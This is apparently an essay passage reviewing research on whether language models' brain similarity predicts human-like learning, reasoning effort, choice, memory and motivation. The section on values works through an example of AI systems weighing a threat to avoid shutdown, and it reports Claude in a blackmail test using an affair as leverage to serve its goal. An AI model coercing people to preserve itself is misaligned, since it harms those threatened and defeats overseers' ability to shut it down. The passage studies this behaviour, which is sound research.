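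Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, used a similarity measure to compare how a two-layer GPT-2 represented 20 sentences per language before and after it learned German or Finnish. Their results are preliminary because they trained only one model per condition. Comparing a model with its earlier state suits a question about learning much better than comparing it with an adult's brain.

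Brain similarity wouldn't have predicted that the critical period would be missing. The near-perfect scores of GPT-2 models on the passages did the most to popularize the idea that language models are brain-like, yet ordinary GPT-2 training doesn't reproduce the human pattern. Comparing a model with brain scans could detect the consequence, because a model that has forgotten German should match German listeners less well, but someone would have to run the training first.

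One idea is that spaced practice works because learners partly forget a lesson between sessions. These models forgot far more drastically than adults do, so a long enough gap filled with other training could erase the lesson instead of weakening it.

### Do models work longer on harder problems?

Reasoning models are language models trained, with rewards for correct answers, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of these steps tracks human effort. They gave people and models the same problems, from simple sums to coloured-grid puzzles, and compared people's response times with the number of tokens the models wrote. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the two measures averaged 0.57 across problems of the same type, and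 was 0.97 across the averages for seven types of problem.

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* quotes Evelina Fedorenko, whose laboratory ran the study, calling the convergence "really quite striking" because the engineers weren't aiming for it. It also says that the researchers still want to know whether the models represent information as the brain does, which they regard as a separate question from the match in effort.

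Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, varied the length of a model's written reasoning. If the steps were like human effort, cutting them short should reduce accuracy. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at four effort settings and once with no written reasoning, and accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for sums with two-digit numbers as for sums with single digits, while people took longer over the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the models learned to write more for harder problems because their training examples were longer for those problems.

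Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, repeated the comparison with two sizes of the same model and three effort settings. Within tasks, tokens and response times correlated at between 0.24 and 0.91, and the effort setting barely affected these correlations. They took this to suggest that training fixes how the model divides its effort. But the setting also barely changed how much the models wrote, so the correlations had little reason to shift, and the statistical tests were inconclusive.

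Their arithmetic results are better evidence. They compared easier and harder sums, such as two numbers against three, or sums without carrying against sums with it. The models wrote more for the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons, but the three settings gave nearly the same output, so this is closer to 16 comparisons than 48. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same difference. A habit of writing more whenever a problem looks hard wouldn't obviously produce this difference.

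Hu and Wang also describe an earlier experiment with models trained to copy a reasoning model's written steps. These models also produced long reasoning, but its length correlated with human response times at only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. This counts against Vankov and colleagues' explanation, because if it were right, a model trained directly on the examples should match people at least as well.

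According to Hu and Wang, De Varda and coworkers replied to their critics that the match holds at the "rational" level, not the level of algorithms, because any efficient solver should spend more effort on problems that need more steps. This defence is reasonable, and it explains why the finding carries over without any shared mechanism. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, extends the finding to abductive reasoning, which means working out the best explanation for some facts. The form of these problems gives no clue to their difficulty. Models and people also tended to make similar errors on them.

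A brain score for the language network couldn't have predicted these results, because people solve such problems mostly with other parts of the brain. The base model that developers start from can match the language network well, but it learns to write out long reasoning only in later training. The experiment on copied reasoning suggests that the type of training determines how closely the length of the reasoning follows human effort.

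### Choosing and remembering

Centaur comes closest of all these projects to a general model of human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They kept the original weights fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

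They then tested Centaur on people it hadn't trained on. They measured the average negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. The typical probability was about 64% for Centaur (a score of 0.44), 56% for Llama (0.58), and 57% for models that psychologists had built for the particular experiments (0.56). Centaur beat these specialist models in all but one experiment.

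Centaur also predicted people's choices in new situations. It had trained on an experiment in which people choose spaceships to search for treasure, and it still did better than Llama and the specialist model when the story was about magic carpets. It also beat Llama on logic questions, scoring 1.65 to Llama's 1.92 (lower is better), although Binz and colleagues had kept logical reasoning out of its training. But the questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers. If these did too, a model that gave each answer an equal chance would score log 5, or about 1.61, which is better than either model.

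Binz and colleagues then found that Centaur's activations predicted the fMRI responses of people doing the spaceship task better than Llama's did, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. Their 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, reports only a marginal advantage for material far from the model's training. So a model that learns to predict people's behaviour in a task can come to match their brains better during that task. This is the most direct evidence that matching behaviour and matching brain activity are connected. The connection doesn't require a shared mechanism, though, because a person's brain activity reflects what she has just seen and is about to choose, and a model that predicts her choice must carry some of the same information.

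Critics doubt that Centaur reaches its predictions the way people reach their choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* proposes that it relies on a shortcut, such as predicting that someone who has switched between two options several times will probably switch again, whatever the task is about. Consistent with this, Centaur still beats the usual cognitive models by a wide margin when researchers remove crucial information about the task. Vankov and colleagues cite a test in which Centaur perfectly repeated a list of 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven.

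Digit span tests show how a finding about people can fail to carry over even to a model that researchers built to behave like them. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* explains that language models keep their whole input available, which removes most of the limits that come from storing information. Limits could still arise when a model has to rearrange items, because the items interfere with each other. A psychologist would therefore need to know why people have a small working memory before applying that finding to a model.

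A language model's poor score on a test doesn't prove that it has the same limit as people. In an n-back task, people say whether the current item matches the one *n* steps earlier, and they get worse as *n* grows. Researchers found a similar decline in GPT-3.5 and inferred that its memory was limited in a similar way. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, point out that a model may do badly because it hasn't understood the instructions.

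Other human tendencies do appear in models, but in different strengths. People are more likely to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* finds this in most of the models it tests, but on one classic logic puzzle the large models generally outperform people and make somewhat different errors. People also tend to go along with defaults and other "nudges" in how choices are presented. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* shows that AI agents do too, but that extra reasoning makes the strongest models less susceptible. Their susceptibility therefore depends partly on a setting that someone else can change, unlike a person's. With a default option, low reasoning in GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimum.

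### Knowing what people value

Brain similarity gives even less guidance about what a model will pursue. As the defender of convergence in the forum debate conceded, two agents can share a picture of the world and want different things. A standard formula from decision theory shows how they come to act differently:

value of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) · U(outcome).

P is how likely the agent thinks each outcome is, and U is how much the agent wants it. Suppose two AI systems have the same concept of a threat and the same beliefs about what it would achieve. Both think they would have a 0.8 chance of avoiding shutdown if they made a threat and a 0.1 chance if they did nothing, and both assign staying on a value of 1. If the first assigns the threat itself a value of −0.2, threatening is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to it, so it threatens. If the second assigns the threat a value of −2, threatening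 is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 to it, so it does nothing.

Before the extra training, Claude misbehaved in the blackmail test even though it had the concept of blackmail. In a typical response, it recognized that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, then decided that its main goal came first. Models also misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though changing the name doesn't change what a model knows about blackmail.

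Recordings from the language network reveal especially little about motivation. They show how a person processes a sentence such as "She wants to keep her job", and a model can match that activity without wanting anything similar. People with severe damage to their language areas still have likes, fears and ambitions. Reward depends largely on other regions, including the striatum.

Scanning those regions instead would help less than it seems. A model whose activity predicted a woman's reward responses would have learned what she likes, but it need not share her tastes. To find out what a system pursues, researchers have to watch what it does when its goals conflict with people's goals, preferably in situations unlike those it was trained on.

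Human psychology can still influence a model through the text it learns from. Kutasov and colleagues wrote stories in which AI characters set healthy boundaries and handle criticism calmly, on the theory that the model's idea of a character draws heavily on human psychology. Adding such stories to the training documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail was responsible, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well. Either way, the reason to expect an effect is that the model has read a great deal about people, not that it has a particular brain score.

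### When nobody has run the test

Once a direct test exists, the analogy with the brain adds little. Suppose that a researcher thinks it 50% likely that language models have a critical period, and that a good brain score raises this to 55%. She then trains the models and finds none, a result 20 times as likely if there is no critical period as if there is one. Her estimate falls to about 6%, compared with 5% if she had ignored the brain score. (The numbers are invented, but any strong test would have much the same effect.)

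Direct tests also have limits. Constantinescu and colleagues trained models that are tiny by current standards, and a far larger one might forget less. But applying a result from a small language model to a large one is usually safer than applying a result from a person to either, because the two models share more of the relevant links.

For findings that nobody has tested, how much a brain score helps depends on how close the finding is to what the scanner recorded, which was mostly adults understanding ordinary sentences:

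| Human finding | Distance from the recordings | What someone would have to assume to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentences people find odd or alike in meaning | Close | The model uses the information that predicts the brain when it makes such judgements |
| Which words slow readers down | Close | The model hasn't become much better than people at guessing the next word |
| How a long gap in a sentence strains memory | Further | The model stores earlier words as people do |
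| How hard people find a logic problem | Far | A match with language areas extends to the areas used for reasoning |
| How practice, its timing and the age of learning affect people | Far | The model changes with experience as people do |
| How far training transfers | Far | The same, and its features connect skills in the same way |
| What motivates people | Furthest | The model wants what it can describe |

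Even findings close to what the brain comparisons measure need care, because the link between brain scores and reading times in the Pythia models broke down as training went on. For more distant findings, a better kind of recording might help. In *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues compare a reasoning model with the behaviour and brain activity of people learning unfamiliar games in a scanner. Data like these at least record learning as it happens, so a match would bear on how people learn as well as how they read.
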